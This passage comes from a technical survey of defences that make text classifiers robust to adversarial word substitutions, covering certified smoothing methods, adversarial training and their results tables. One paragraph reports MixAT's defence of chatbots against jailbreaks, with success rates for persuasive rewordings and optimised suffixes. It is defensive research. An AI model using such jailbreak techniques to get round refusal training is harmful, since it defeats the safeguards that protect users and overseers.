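An attacker who inserts a single word steps outside both SAFER's certificate and RanMASK's, since both compare texts of equal length. CERT-ED covers insertions, deletions and substitutions together. To make a copy, it deletes each word independently with probability *p*. If the attacker has substituted *r* words, the chance that a copy has lost all of them is *p*ʳ, and what remains could equally have come from the original. At most 1 − *p*ʳ of the vote can change, so the label is safe if its lead exceeds 2(1 − *p*ʳ). Huang, Marchant and colleagues prove that substitutions are the worst case, so the same formula covers any mixture of *r* edits. Solving for *r* gives

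*r* = ⌊log_*p* ((2 − lead) / 2)⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With *p* = 0.9 and a vote of 97% to 3%, the lead is 0.94 and *r* = 6. With *p* = 0.5, the same vote certifies no edits at all.

The comparison with RanMASK used RoBERTa, 4,000 copies per text and 95% confidence, and both methods removed 90% of the words.

| Texts | Average words | RanMASK: clean accuracy | RanMASK: median changes certified | CERT-ED: clean accuracy | CERT-ED: median edits certified |
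|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 92.4% | 4 | 91.7% | 3 |
| IMDB | 231 | 86.9% | 2 | 88.3% | 2 |
| Spam emails | 228 | 97.7% | 6 | 97.8% | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 97.9% | 6 | 98.3% | 6 |
| Satirical news | 385 | 92.1% | 4 | 93.2% | 5 |

Huang, Marchant and colleagues warn that the two radii are not comparable because they measure different distances. But a substitution counts as one edit, so a certificate for six edits covers everything a certificate for six substitutions does, plus insertions and deletions. CERT-ED therefore has the stronger result when the medians are equal. On AG News, a certificate for three edits and one for four substitutions each cover texts that the other does not.

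The CERT-ED paper compares the two methods on a single scale by counting the texts in each certified set, assuming a vocabulary of 50,265 words. CERT-ED certifies up to 10¹⁰ times as many texts as RanMASK on the satirical news at the same accuracy. Nearly all of these texts are gibberish, so the count is a poor measure of robustness to the edits an attacker would want to make. CERT-ED is also faster because its copies are shorter. It took 3.3 seconds per IMDB review, against 13.3 for RanMASK.

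In *Text-CRS*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) certify four operations separately, each with its own kind of randomness. For synonym substitution, they replace words with random synonyms, choosing close ones more often than distant ones, and measure an attack by adding up the closeness ranks of its substitutes. A radius of 200 on a 50-word text, for example, allows every word to become one of its four closest synonyms. For reordering, they shuffle the words and measure an attack by the total number of positions it moves them. For deletion, they shuffle the words and blank out some of them, and for insertion, they shuffle the words and add noise to the word vectors.

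The certificates for insertion and deletion cover fewer edits than their names suggest. Deleting the first word of a 100-word text moves the other 99 words one place each and sends an empty slot 99 places to the end, a total movement of 198 places. The largest radius that shuffling can certify for this text is 100, even with a unanimous vote. Huang, Marchant and colleagues conclude that the method can't guarantee robustness to one arbitrary deletion in any text longer than two words. Their calculation assumes that the text fills the model's fixed input length. Deleting a word from a short text followed by padding causes less movement, so some of those deletions would be covered.

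The published results of the main methods show how little a bare percentage means.

| Method | Permitted changes | Result on IMDB | Copies and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | Any number of words, listed synonyms only | 87.35% of reviews certified (BERT) | 5,000, 99% |
| Text-CRS | One operation at a time, within a radius | Synonyms 89.6%, reordering 92.2%, insertion 90.8%, deletion 91.4% (BERT) | 100,000, 99.9% |
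| RanMASK | Any *d* words, any replacement | Median *d* of 2 (RoBERTa) | 4,000, 95% |
| CERT-ED | Any *r* edits | Median *r* of 2 (RoBERTa) | 4,000, 95% |

The Text-CRS percentages apparently include every certified text, however small its radius, which helps to explain why the score for reordering is higher than the 91.5% clean accuracy of an ordinary BERT. In the same tests, SAFER certified 86.4%. The median of two allows for replacements that SAFER forbids, so it is stronger than it looks beside these percentages.

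### Noise on the vectors instead of the words

Randomised smoothing came from image classification, where the usual noise is Gaussian (drawn from a bell curve). Zhang, Hong and colleagues use it for insertions. If the top label gets a share *p*_A of the vote and the runner-up *p*_B, the vote is safe for every change to the vectors with an L2 length below

(σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and a vote of 90% to 10%, the radius is 0.64.

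This again raises the question of which real words the ε-ball contains. Huang, Marchant and colleagues found that the radii in *Text-CRS* were smaller than the largest distance between two word vectors, so they could not cover the insertion of an arbitrary word. SAFER and RanMASK avoid this problem by defining both the noise and the attack in words. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) combines the two approaches, using layers that add Gaussian noise inside the network and a step that masks words.

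### Large language models and certificates without sampling

Smoothing suits large models because it treats them as black boxes, which is why *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) adopts it. However, each certificate based on 5,000 copies requires 5,000 runs of the model. *CluCERT* randomly masks some of a text's words, replaces them with similar ones and takes a vote, much as SAFER does. *AdaptDel* (2025) extends CERT-ED with an adaptive deletion rate, which may help with short texts, where deleting 90% of the words leaves very little to classify.

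Some certificates for language models cover added text and guarantee nothing about word substitutions. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* describes a 2023 method that randomly deletes tokens to certify against suffixes and insertions. Its radii can be very large, but its certified accuracy depends closely on how well a detector performs on the original text. Another 2023 defence randomly perturbs characters and gives no certificate for a particular input.

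*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) certifies predictions without a vote or a confidence level. It computes a bound *G* on how much a single-character edit can change the difference between two labels' scores. If the correct label leads by *m*, the prediction withstands at least ⌊*m*/*G*⌋ edits, so a lead of 2.6 with *G* = 1 guarantees robustness to two edits. The method, LipsLev, keeps *G* at or below 1 by dividing each layer's output by the largest factor by which that layer can magnify a change, as *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains.

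LipsLev works for character-level convolutional networks, so it does not yet apply to BERT or larger models. Its radius is also measured in character edits. Changing "good" to "great" takes four edits, so a certificate for two edits covers many typos but few synonyms.

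## Does training on continuous perturbations protect against word substitution?

Adversarial training tries to make a classifier robust by exposing it to harmful changes while it learns. For each training text, a program searches for a change that increases the network's error, and the network then learns to give the correct label in spite of that change. The goal is to find the parameters θ that minimise

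the average over training texts of [ max *L*(θ, *x*′, *y*) over all *x*′ in *N*(*x*) ],

where *L* is the error on the changed input *x*′, *y* is the correct label and *N*(*x*) is the set of changes that the program may try. For a real network, the program can only approximate the inner maximum. It finds a bad change but perhaps not the worst one, so it may underestimate the worst-case error. IBP training minimises an upper bound on that error instead, which is why it can produce certificates and adversarial training can't.

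### Searching a ball, a hull or real texts

Miyato and colleagues search an L2 ball around the embedded text in a single step. They compute the gradient *g* of the error with respect to the word vectors and add ε*g*/‖*g*‖, which moves the text to the edge of the ball in the direction where the error rises fastest. They also rescale the word vectors to a fixed mean and variance, because otherwise the network could learn vectors so long that a step of length ε would hardly matter.

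Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several shorter steps (uphill, in this case, despite the name). If δ is the change so far and α is the step length, the next change is

Π(δ + α*g*/‖*g*‖),

where the projection Π shortens any vector longer than ε to length ε and leaves the others alone. In the earlier example, "good" lies at (0, 0), "nice" at (0.3, 0) and "great" at (0, 0.4). Suppose that ε = 0.4, α = 0.2, the search has reached "nice" and the gradient there is (3, 4). The gradient has length 5, so the step is 0.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.12, 0.16) and leads to (0.42, 0.16). That point is 0.45 from "good", outside the ball, so the projection pulls it back to about (0.37, 0.14), where there is no word.

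*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) makes this procedure less wasteful. Each PGD step already requires a pass through the network, and that pass can also supply the gradient for the network's parameters. FreeLB averages these gradients over all the steps and updates the network once, so the network learns from points at several distances, not only from the last one. The method was designed to improve performance on ordinary text, and it raised BERT's average score on a standard set of language tasks from 78.3 to 79.4. Zhu and colleagues call their attacker "strictly stronger" than one who edits text, because it can make changes that no edit can. This is true only if the ball also contains the replacement words, and at ε = 0.2 the ball around "good" contains neither "nice" nor "great".

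Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, search the convex hull of each word's substitution set. Their method, ASCC, represents a point in the hull as a weighted average of the permitted words' vectors, Σ *w*ⱼ*v*ⱼ. To stay inside, the weights must be non-negative and add up to 1. ASCC gives each word an unrestricted number *u*ⱼ and applies the softmax function:

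*w*ⱼ = exp(*u*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*u*ₖ).

The weights are exponentials divided by their sum, so they are always positive and add up to 1, and gradient ascent can change the *u*ⱼ freely, without projection. If all three words in the example have *u* = 0, the point is the centre of the triangle, (0.10, 0.13). If the search raises *u* for "nice" to 2, that word's weight becomes 0.79 and the point moves to (0.24, 0.04).

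A mixture of words is not itself a word, so ASCC also penalises the entropy of the weights, −Σ *w*ⱼ log *w*ⱼ, which is about 1.1 for an even mixture of three words and approaches 0 as the weight concentrates on one word. The network then learns to label the original text correctly and to give nearly the same probabilities at the harmful point.

In *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, Ivgi and Berant (2021) train on real texts found by search. Earlier work usually attacked a finished network once, added the resulting adversarial texts to the training data and trained a new network, a method Ivgi and Berant call offline augmentation. In their online version, half of every training batch consists of texts that an attack has just found against the current network, so the attack adapts as the network's weaknesses change. Their attack, BFF, can return to an earlier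 text when its current line of substitutions stops helping.

### Results when the defender knows the synonyms

Dong and colleagues compared several kinds of training on IMDB and ran the attacks on 1,000 test reviews. The attacker and the defender used the same substitution lists. For ball training, they tried radii from 0.1 to 1 and reported the best result.

| Training | LSTM, clean | LSTM, genetic attack | LSTM, PWWS | CNN, clean | CNN, genetic attack | CNN, PWWS |
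|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 88.5% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 87.2% | 7.0% | 11.3% |
| L2 ball | 84.6% | 20.1% | 11.7% | 84.5% | 36.7% | 46.2% |
| Box (IBP) | 76.8% | 64.7% | 59.6% | 81.0% | 75.0% | 69.5% |
| Real words chosen by gradient | 83.2% | 72.5% | 66.7% | 80.3% | 51.2% | 74.1% |
| Convex hull (ASCC) | 82.5% | 79.0% | 77.1% | 81.7% | 78.2% | 76.2% |

Ball training helped, but much less than training on regions or words taken from the attacker's substitution lists. For BERT, ASCC, which trains on such regions, raised accuracy under the genetic attack from 16.4% to 70.2% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.2% to 77.5%.

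Ivgi and Berant let attacks change at most 10% of the words in a text and filtered the substitutions for grammar, fluency and meaning. People labelled 96% of the attacked IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 98% of the originals. The table gives results for BERT on IMDB and for RoBERTa on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. A text counts as correct under attack only if the model classifies it correctly under both BFF and TextFooler.

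| Training | IMDB, clean | IMDB, under attack | BoolQ, clean | BoolQ, under attack | Training time on IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 93.4% | 41.2% | 84.5% | 50.0% | 1× |
| FreeLB | 93.9% | 62.5% | 85.5% | 55.8% | 1.8× |
| Eight random versions of each text | 93.8% | 60.9% | 86.1% | 61.3% | 8× |
| BFF, offline | 93.7% | 54.3% | 85.8% | 62.3% | 60× |
| BFF, online | 94.2% | 78.9% | 86.5% | 68.7% | 271× |

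Online search gave the best protection, including against a genetic attack it had not trained on (81.9% on IMDB, compared with 54.1% for normal training). FreeLB gave less protection, a gap that Ivgi and Berant stress, but on IMDB it achieved more than half of online search's improvement in less than a hundredth of the training time, and it beat offline augmentation. None of these methods reduced clean accuracy on either dataset.

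### Results when the defender does not know the synonyms

In practice, a defender can't choose which synonyms an attacker uses. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) therefore built the attacker's synonym lists from counter-fitted vectors and the defender's from ordinary GloVe vectors. They compared ten existing defences and one of their own, all using BERT, under the same limits on attacks. An attack could change at most 30% of the words in a news text or 10% in an IMDB review, choose from at most 50 synonyms per word and make at most 50 queries per word of text. It also had to keep the sentence similarity between the altered text and the original at 0.84 or higher. They measured accuracy under attack on 1,000 randomly chosen texts.

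| Defence | AG News, clean | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, clean | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| Training on attacked texts | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 91.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| PGD | 94.7% | 24.8% | 39.4% | 93.2% | 26.0% | 21.0% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 93.0% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
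| ASCC | 92.3% | 28.2% | 32.7% | 87.8% | 19.4% | 11.0% |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 39.3% | 91.5% | 39.5% | 38.5% |
| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 49.5% | 92.3% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 93.2% | 45.3% | 39.9% |

FreeLB++, Li and colleagues' own variant of FreeLB, takes more steps and drops the projection. It had the best accuracy in this table under both attacks on IMDB and under TextFooler on AG News, without using synonyms in training. Under BERT-Attack on AG News, it did slightly worse than the original FreeLB and clearly worse than RanMASK.

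FreeLB++ came from a test of different perturbation radii (ε). Under TextFooler, accuracy with FreeLB rose from 30.5% at ε = 0.01 to 36.1% at 0.1 and 45.8% at 1. With PGD it rose from 21.8% to 43.6% and then 45.2%. Removing the limit gave the same results as ε = 1, because the fixed number and length of steps already kept perturbations within that radius. Clean accuracy stayed near 95% throughout. Under BERT-Attack, larger radii helped PGD but not FreeLB, whose accuracy went from 43.6% to 40.0% and then 42.5%. More steps improved accuracy under attack up to 30 steps for FreeLB++ and 10 for PGD, after which it fell. Li and colleagues suggest that the search then reaches points too unlike the original text.

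Ball training looks poor in Dong and colleagues' results but good in Li and colleagues'. The change of synonym lists explains part of the difference, but the two studies also used different networks and versions of ball training. Ivgi and Berant note that methods that work with the vectors of particular words also can't swap a word for a synonym with a different number of tokens.

### Rankers, reward models and chatbots

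Tamber and colleagues tested whether protection against one kind of attack carries over to another. They trained retrievers, which find relevant passages in a large collection; rerankers, which put the best matches in order; and reward models, which score chatbot answers. The attacker edits an irrelevant passage until it ranks first, or a rejected chatbot answer until it scores higher than the preferred one.

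PGD training perturbed the token vectors by one gradient step within an L2 ball around them. HotFlip training swapped real tokens, using gradients to choose the swaps. Combined training used both methods and added typos and inserted text. The table gives the average number of edits an attack needed, counting each failed attack as 512. The masked-model attack uses a masked language model to generate candidate replacements.

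| Model | Attack in the test | No adversarial training | PGD | HotFlip training | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | HotFlip | 16 | 17 | 18 | 24 |
| Retriever | Masked model | 34 | 36 | 35 | 44 |
| Reranker | HotFlip | 62 | 76 | 178 | 151 |
| Reranker | Masked model | 88 | 91 | 111 | 116 |
| Reward model | HotFlip | 94 | 123 | 258 | 272 |
| Reward model | Masked model | 49 | 66 | 76 | 83 |

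PGD made every attack in the table slower, but usually not by much. HotFlip training gave rerankers and reward models far more protection against HotFlip, but most of that advantage disappeared against the masked-model attack, which succeeded more than 90% of the time regardless of training. But that attack's replacements only have to fit the context, so after dozens of edits some of the "irrelevant" passages may have become relevant.

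Protection against swaps did not reliably extend to inserted text. Adding an unrelated sentence to a relevant passage raised the reranker's score 21.1% of the time without adversarial training and 20.1% of the time with PGD. Training on inserted sentences cut this rate to 0.2%. PGD improved ordinary performance from 57.0 to 58.1 for retrievers and from 61.5 to 62.2 for rerankers, but did not change it for reward models.

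Tamber and colleagues also used the reward models to train chatbots. An AI judge preferred the chatbot trained with the medium-strength combined reward model in 46% of comparisons and the one trained with an ordinary reward model in 40% to 43%, depending on the training settings.

*MixAT* (2025) combines the two kinds of training more directly, for chatbots that should refuse harmful requests. It first rewords a request and then searches an L2 ball around the rewording:

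*N*(*x*) = {*x*′ + δ : *x*′ is a rewording of *x* and ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε}.

The main measure is the share of requests for which at least one of several attacks succeeds. For the model Zephyr-7B, this was 100% without a defence, 67.5% after training on balls around the original requests and 77.5% after training on rewordings alone. Persuasive rewordings still succeeded on 25% of requests after training on balls, while optimised suffixes succeeded on 55% after training on rewordings.

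MixAT reduced the main measure to 15%. A simpler version, which alternates between training on rewordings and training on balls around the original request, reached 22.5%. All the rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests a test of 40 requests. The two versions would then differ by only three. Most of the gain apparently comes from using both kinds of training, regardless of where the ball is centred. These attacks reword or extend a request, so the result is only indirect evidence about word substitution in classifiers.

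### Covering the substitutes or smoothing the network

Training on continuous perturbations could help in two ways. The perturbation region may cover the vectors of real substitutes, so the network in effect learns to classify those words correctly. Or the training may make the network less sensitive to small changes in general, including substitutions that the search never reached.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of coverage by giving the defender the attacker's synonym lists and changing nothing else. ASCC's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rose from 28.2% to 39.0%, so about 11 points depend on covering the right words. The other 9 points of improvement over undefended BERT may not come from smoothing, because the defender's original lists already overlapped with the attacker's. About 70% of the defender's words were also in the attacker's vocabulary, and for those words, 73% of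 the defender's synonyms were on the attacker's lists.

Dong and colleagues' results with an entropy penalty also suggest that coverage matters. Their CNN scored 61.6% under PWWS on IMDB without the penalty and 75.7% with it. The penalty left the hull unchanged and only moved the training points closer to real words.

ASCC can also change the word vectors themselves. In ball training, the search adds δ to the original word's vector and doesn't use the vectors of its synonyms. In ASCC, the harmful point is a mixture of the synonyms' vectors, and training adjusts all of them. Dong and colleagues froze the trained vectors and trained a new LSTM on them in the normal way. It scored 73.4% under the genetic attack, compared with 7.9% for an LSTM with GloVe vectors and 79.0% for full ASCC training. Most of the protection was therefore in the vectors. Smoother later layers can't explain this, because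 the new LSTM learned its layers without any defence.

There is strong evidence for smoothing too. FreeLB at ε = 0.01 raised accuracy under TextFooler from about 19% to 30.5%, even though a ball that small probably contains no other word. In BERT-tiny, the two closest tokens are 0.03 apart in the L∞ norm, so every pair is at least 0.03 apart in L2. The larger BERT in this test has a different embedding, but its closest tokens would have to be three times closer together than BERT-tiny's for even one substitution to fit in the ball. FreeLB++ also scored 51.5% on AG News without synonym lists, while ASCC scored 39.0% using the attacker's own lists.

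Bouri and colleagues penalised the network's slopes and curvature instead of training on altered inputs. Under the PWWS attack, their CNN kept the correct label on 80.3% of the IMDB reviews it had first classified correctly, compared with 0.6% for a normally trained CNN. Its accuracy on unaltered reviews was 79.4%, so it classified about 64% of all reviews correctly under attack, still far more than the normally trained network.

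It is less clear whether this beats ASCC. On Yahoo questions under PWWS, Bouri and colleagues list ASCC at 58.4% and their own method at 88.6%. Their method's clean accuracy there is only 63.3%, so the 88.6% must be a share of the texts it classified correctly before the attack, which amounts to 56% of all texts. Their figures for IBP on IMDB closely match those of Jia and colleagues, who count all texts. If their ASCC figure also counts all texts, ASCC is slightly ahead.

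Random noise is not enough to smooth a classifier. When Miyato and colleagues replaced their adversarial steps with random steps of scaled length, the error on unmodified IMDB reviews fell only from 7.39% to 7.20%, compared with 6.21% for adversarial steps. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to the gradient, so it hardly tests the network. Adversarial steps also moved "bad" from the third-nearest neighbour of "good" to the nineteenth, so even ball training changes how particular words relate to each other.

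A cleaner experiment would train one network on hulls of real synonyms and another on hulls of the same size and shape pointing in random directions, then attack both with the same synonyms. Any advantage of the first network would be due to its training hulls covering those synonyms.

Part of the measured gain may come from overconfidence rather than from coverage or smoothing. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows that adversarial training can make a classifier so confident that attacks fail to find substitutions that would change its label. Suppose the correct label's raw score leads by 40 before a substitution and by 30 after it. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds both probabilities to 1, so the attacker can't detect that the substitution helped. Dividing the scores by 20 leaves every label unchanged but gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.82,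 which lets the attack continue. In the cases the paper examines, such a correction removes most of the apparent robustness.

Vote counts hide an attacker's progress in much the same way, as Zeng and colleagues found with RanMASK. In Li and colleagues' tests, SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News was 31.8% with averaged scores and 78.6% with votes, so they recommend averaged scores for comparing defences. Their test of FreeLB++ predates the advice to rescale confidence, so some of FreeLB++'s lead could also come from scores that hide the attacker's progress. TextFooler averaged 1,026 queries per IMDB review against FreeLB++ and 488 against undefended BERT. This could happen if harmful texts were rarer or if the scores were less informative.

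## Does robustness to word substitution extend to negation, sarcasm and other changes of wording?

A classifier can withstand every permitted word swap in a review and still misclassify the same opinion in different words. In La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's example, a model that is robust on "the movie was good" may also classify "the film was good" and "the film was nice" correctly. That doesn't show it will be right on "an enjoyable thriller", which means much the same but has a different number of words. They argue that such cases matter because, by Zipf's law, a few words are very common and a huge number are rare, so unusual wordings make up a sizeable part of ordinary text. Lists of near neighbours don't cover these wordings.

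They propose a different requirement, semantic robustness, which is that a model handle a linguistic phenomenon such as negation about as well as it handles the task in general.

### Oracles, rules and averages

The definition starts from an oracle, an idealised judge written Ω. If the task is to label film reviews, the oracle correctly labels every text that expresses a judgement about a film and rejects everything else, such as a recipe. A real classifier makes mistakes, and it would also label the recipe as if it were a review.

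A linguistic rule *R* takes a text *s* and a task *T* and produces a set of new texts *S*′, all of which the oracle must accept. The rule may add, remove or replace words. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's main example is shallow negation, which reverses the sentiment of a text once. It can turn "the movie was good" into "the movie was not good", "a bad film" or "it is false that the movie is good". It can't produce "it is false that the movie wasn't good", because that sentence contains two negations. The original is positive and the three new texts are negative, so a good classifier has to change its answer, which the classical definitions would count as a failure.

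A model is locally semantically robust to the rule at *s* if

𝔼[*p*′] ≥ *p* − τ,

where *p* is the model's performance on the task, *p*′ is its performance on the new texts, 𝔼 is the average over *S*′ and τ is a small tolerance. With *p* = 0.90 and τ = 0.05, the model must average at least 0.85 on the negated texts. Global semantic robustness extends the requirement to a whole test set. In practice, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska compare accuracy on an ordinary test set with accuracy on separate texts that contain the phenomenon.

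A useless model can satisfy this requirement, just as it can satisfy the classical definition, which compares new predictions with old ones. A classifier that always predicts "positive" is correct on half of a balanced test set both before and after negation reverses every label, so it passes even with τ = 0.

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska also state that a rule can express discrete robustness by returning the texts in the discrete ball. (No rule can express continuous robustness, since rules produce texts and most vectors in an ε-ball don't correspond to any text.) Their claim about discrete robustness is true only under conditions they don't state. The oracle must accept every text in the ball, which excludes a ball containing "the movie was lettuce". All the texts must also share the original's label, which excludes a ball containing "the movie was bad".

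Finally, the required average must be high enough to rule out any error. With *p* = 1 and τ = 0, the average must be 1, so the model must get every text right, provided each text counts towards the average. For *N* equally weighted texts, any τ below 1/*N* has the same effect, because one error lowers the average by 1/*N*. With a larger tolerance, a model can meet the average requirement and still make many errors. At τ = 0.01, it could misclassify 10²⁹ of the 10³¹ versions of a typical IMDB review.

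An average is reasonable for negation in ordinary writing, where nobody is searching for the phrasing that the model handles worst. But a rule doesn't have to be tested with an average. A template with three slots and ten words for each slot has 1,000 versions, and a computer can check them all.

### Small networks on negation, mixed sentiment and sarcasm

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska tested four kinds of network on SST-2, the two-label version of the SST film reviews. The networks were fully connected, convolutional (CNN), LSTM and self-attention, with about 40,000 parameters each. They cut or padded every text to 25 words and represented each word by 50 numbers. They trained 20 networks for each condition.

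The test texts came from templates, sentences with slots that a program fills from short word lists.

- For shallow negation, "This thriller movie is not very boring" is positive, and "It is false that this comedy movie is extremely good" is negative.
- For mixed sentiment, "A very poor plot for a very good movie" is positive.
- For sarcasm, a request to throw a very long comedy into the ocean "and thank me later" is negative.

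Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal (2019) collected a second set of test sentences in *Sentiment analysis is not solved!*. They chose sentences that a group of leading classifiers had all got wrong and annotated them for 18 phenomena, including negation and sarcasm. The sentences come from ordinary writing, but this selection makes them harder than average.

All four kinds of network scored about 0.90 on the SST-2 test set. On the templates, their average accuracy was 0.40–0.48 for negation, 0.47–0.55 for mixed sentiment and 0.47–0.56 for sarcasm. Guessing would give 0.5 if the labels are balanced. A score of 0.40 on negation would be expected from networks that respond to "boring" and largely ignore "not".

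Adding the sentences of Barnes and colleagues to the training data helped some networks. On negation, LSTMs rose from 0.48 to 0.64 and self-attention networks from 0.48 to 0.60, while the other two kinds of network hardly changed. On sarcasm, self-attention networks rose from 0.52 to 0.62, but LSTMs fell from 0.56 to 0.48. The reported gains come from the most favourable setting, which multiplied the added sentences by 750. A factor of 500 brought no improvement, and a factor of 1,000 or more made results worse.

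La Malfa and Kwiatkowska compared normal training with IBP training on fully connected networks (FC) and CNNs. This comparison is the most relevant to the classical notions of robustness. The table gives average accuracy.

| Phenomenon and network | Templates, normal | Templates, ε = 0.001 | Templates, ε = 0.01 | Barnes sentences, normal | Barnes sentences, ε = 0.001 | Barnes sentences, ε = 0.01 |
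|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation, FC | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Negation, CNN | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Mixed sentiment, FC | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Mixed sentiment, CNN | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Sarcasm, FC | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Sarcasm, CNN | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.16 |

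IBP training did not reliably help. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska conclude that models robust in the classical sense do about as well as ordinary ones on these phenomena, or worse. Most results in the table fit this conclusion, but CNNs improved on negation, from well below chance to about chance.

The largest drop may be an artifact of the templates. Fully connected networks fell from 0.47 to 0.29 on the template texts with mixed sentiment, but stayed at about 0.70 on the Barnes sentences with mixed sentiment. Each template produces many test texts that differ in only a few words, so a network that misclassifies one of them probably misclassifies most of them.

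The sarcasm figures for CNNs are hardly usable because the networks' scores vary so much. At ε = 0.001, the 20 networks averaged 0.64 with a standard deviation of 0.40. The largest standard deviation possible with that average is 0.48, which would require every network to score either 0 or 1. Both sarcasm templates that the paper prints are negative. If the others are too, a network can score close to 1 by labelling nearly everything negative, or close to 0 by labelling nearly everything positive, whatever it has learned about sarcasm. The printed examples also aren't very sarcastic. A reviewer who would rather die than watch a film is exaggerating, but the literal meaning is already negative.

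BERT, trained normally, did much better.

| Phenomenon | BERT on templates | BERT on Barnes sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Mixed sentiment | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Sarcasm | 0.85 | 0.71 |

BERT's accuracy on the SST-2 test set was 0.90, the same as that of the small networks, so test accuracy did not show how well a model handled negation. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska suspect that the difference comes from BERT's pre-training on large amounts of text. To check, they trained a very deep LSTM without such pre-training. It also reached 0.90 on SST-2 but only 0.58 on negation. But on mixed sentiment and sarcasm it scored 0.67 and 0.70, close to BERT's results on the Barnes sentences. The evidence that pre-training helps is therefore much stronger for negation than for mixed sentiment or sarcasm. They also tested only one BERT, because fine-tuning more would have taken too much computation,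 so it is not known how much its scores would vary.

### Did the IBP networks learn to resist word swaps at all?

The IBP networks learned to tolerate changes of up to 0.001 or 0.01 in each number of a word's vector. The embedding had a diameter of about 3.17, so even 0.01 is only 0.3% of it. For two words to be that close, their vectors would have to differ by at most 0.01 in all 50 numbers. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska don't report the distances between words, but such a close pair seems unlikely. Even the closest tokens in BERT-tiny's embedding are 0.03 apart.

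If the balls contained no other words, the networks had no training against any substitution, and the experiment compares ordinary networks with networks that tolerate tiny changes to their word vectors. That is a fair test of continuous robustness at a small ε, but it provides little evidence about methods built around real synonyms, such as Jia and colleagues' boxes. Bouri and Saoud define a word's synonyms as its nearest neighbours within a chosen Euclidean distance. This definition is useful only if the distance is large enough to include some neighbours.

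In some rows, the results also barely change with ε. On mixed sentiment, fully connected networks scored 0.29 with the smaller balls and 0.28 with balls ten times as wide. The cause may be another effect of IBP training, such as a weaker fit to the training data, rather than the size of the balls.

### Models trained on substitution sets

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, tested models that had been trained on real synonyms. They distinguish fickle errors, where a model changes its answer though the correct label has stayed the same, from obstinate errors, where it keeps its answer though the correct label has changed. Synonym attacks provoke fickle errors. In an example of an obstinate error, BERT classified two questions about the difference between analog and digital systems as duplicates, and its confidence rose after "difference" was changed to "sameness"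 in one of them.

They suspected that training against the first error would increase the second. To test this, they trained models on SAFER's random synonym replacements, without the voting. They then ran two attacks, one that replaced any number of words with synonyms and one that replaced a single word with an antonym from WordNet. The tasks were MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and QQP, where it decides whether two questions are duplicates. These are the results for BERT.

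| Task | Training | Clean accuracy | Synonym attack succeeds | Antonym attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Normal | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| MNLI | A2T | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| MNLI | SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| MNLI | Balanced | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |
| QQP | Normal | 90.8% | 21.2% | 44.9% |
| QQP | A2T | 90.7% | 14.7% | 36.3% |
| QQP | SAFER | 90.9% | 4.8% | 50.1% |
| QQP | Balanced | 90.8% | 15.7% | 16.2% |

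SAFER training made BERT much less likely to change its prediction when a word substitution preserved the meaning, but somewhat more likely to keep its prediction when a substitution changed the correct label. RoBERTa showed the same pattern, with the success rate of antonym attacks on MNLI rising from 56% to 67%. When the attacker added or removed a negation instead, the trade-off appeared on QQP, but there was no significant trade-off on MNLI.

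Chen and colleagues attribute the effect to a mismatch between distance and meaning, because a model that learns to ignore every change within a certain distance also ignores those that alter the meaning. Their choice of synonyms may have made this worse. They took neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 in ordinary GloVe vectors, so some of the "synonyms" were probably antonyms. SAFER training would then have taught the model to disregard exactly the swaps that the second attack uses. Repeating the experiment with counter-fitted synonym lists would show how much of the effect remains. After A2T, a form of adversarial training, antonym attacks on BERT succeeded about as often as before on MNLI and less often on QQP, so training against synonym attacks does not always make a model more vulnerable to antonym attacks.

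The balanced method adds antonyms to the training. For each text *x* it makes a version *x*_syn with synonyms and a version *x*_ant with an antonym, and penalises

max(0, *d*(*x*, *x*_syn) + *m* − *d*(*x*, *x*_ant)),

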